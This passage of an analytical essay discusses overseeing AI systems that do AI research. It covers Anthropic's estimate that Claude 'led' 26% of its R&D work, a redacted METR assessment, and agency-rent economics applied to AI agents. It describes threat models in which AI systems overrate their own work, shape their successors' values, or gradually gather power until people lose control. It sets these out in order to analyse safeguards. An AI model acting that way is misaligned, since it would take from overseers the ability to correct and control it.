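Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported Anthropic's estimate that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. People supervised the work in both months.

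Anthropic used its own models' ratings to make the estimate. Models that favor their own answers might also give themselves too much credit for research, though nobody has shown this happened here. The estimate also doesn't measure control over successors, because Claude could lead a quarter of the research without deciding anything about the next model's values, or lead very little and still grade the examples that shape them. A more useful figure would be the share of training data and grades that models produce without a check by any person or independent system.

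Outside inspectors have also examined Anthropic's research. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company gave METR a high level of access but kept the right to remove confidential information from the published version. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which ones depended on the removed evidence. The public therefore has to take more of the findings on trust than the Council of the Indies did, since the Council received an inspector's full file. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to its own risk teams'.

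In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic discusses AI systems that could design their own successors and writes that it has not reached that point. A developer that wanted to avoid reaching it could reserve some decisions for people. Administrative law offers a precedent, because legislatures and courts have long overseen agencies that know more than they do. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* draws on that law for rules on when an authority may delegate, what it may delegate and which procedures should apply. A developer might let models propose and run experiments, for example, but require people to choose the next model's goals and to keep a set of tests that no earlier model has written, graded or seen.

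This would be slower and more expensive than letting models do everything. It would also let the developer judge each generation without relying on the one before it, which the Mamluk sultans could not do.

### Whether AI agents need rewards

Officials were expensive partly because rulers, like the prince in Myerson's model, had to give them something to lose. Economists call this an agency rent, which is whatever an agent receives beyond the minimum that makes the job worth taking.

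Suppose the furniture company employs a human buyer who would need $1,000 a month to make up for the effort of working carefully. The company cannot see her effort or fine her, so it pays a bonus when the month's results look good. This happens 80% of the time if she is careful and 40% if she is careless. To make care worthwhile, the bonus has to be $2,500. She then receives $2,000 on average, which is $1,000 more than her effort costs her. In general,

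$$\text{rent} = \frac{q\,c}{p - q},$$

where $c$ is the cost of careful work, and $p$ and $q$ are the chances of a bonus with and without it. Better inspection makes it easier to tell careful work from careless work. If the chances became 90% and 10%, the rent would fall to $125.

The formula is hard to apply to the purchasing agent, because we know of nothing an AI model loses by working carefully. The agent buys timber because its training made it likely to follow its instructions. The "rewards" in training are numbers that developers use to adjust the model, and the model does not keep them. The company therefore does not need to pay its agent for ordinary work.

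The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicted that AI systems would gradually gain influence until people could no longer control them. The economist Robin Hanson objected that this implied enormous agency rents, while economic research usually finds modest ones. Christiano replied that modest rents would be enough, because AI systems could collect them over many tasks and become collectively powerful. He argued that people could then suffer in a later conflict with these systems, even if every task had left its principal better off.

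Christiano's reply is partly convincing, because theories of rent explain how much an agent can gain but not what it will do with the gains. Avidius Cassius, for example, earned his commands through good service and then used them to rebel. But Christiano assumes that AI systems can keep what they gain from one task to the next. Expiring permissions and a rule against inheritance would make this much harder.

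Hanson's evidence is also less reassuring than it sounds, because most economic models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent and can enforce a contract. Very few include an agent more capable than its principal. The models therefore provide little evidence about an agent that finds a harmful option nobody had thought of.

Rewards might become useful if future agents had lasting goals and enough power to refuse work. Arbel and colleagues' proposal to let AI-run companies own property relies on a similar idea, that an agent with assets has something to lose. But money and computing power are also parts of a power base. A company that gave them to an agent would be spending resources and making the agent harder to remove, and nobody has yet measured whether agents behave better when they have something to lose.

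The most likely reward for a purchasing agent is less frequent inspection, which a manager may allow after a year without problems because it is convenient for the company. In Liu and colleagues' model of a ruler and an official, suspending supervision works as a reward because the official values the chance to steal. The agent may not value that chance, so the manager would save some time but gain no loyalty. She can reasonably check fewer routine orders if the agent's record is good, but the record may look good partly because the inspector has the same blind spots as the agent.
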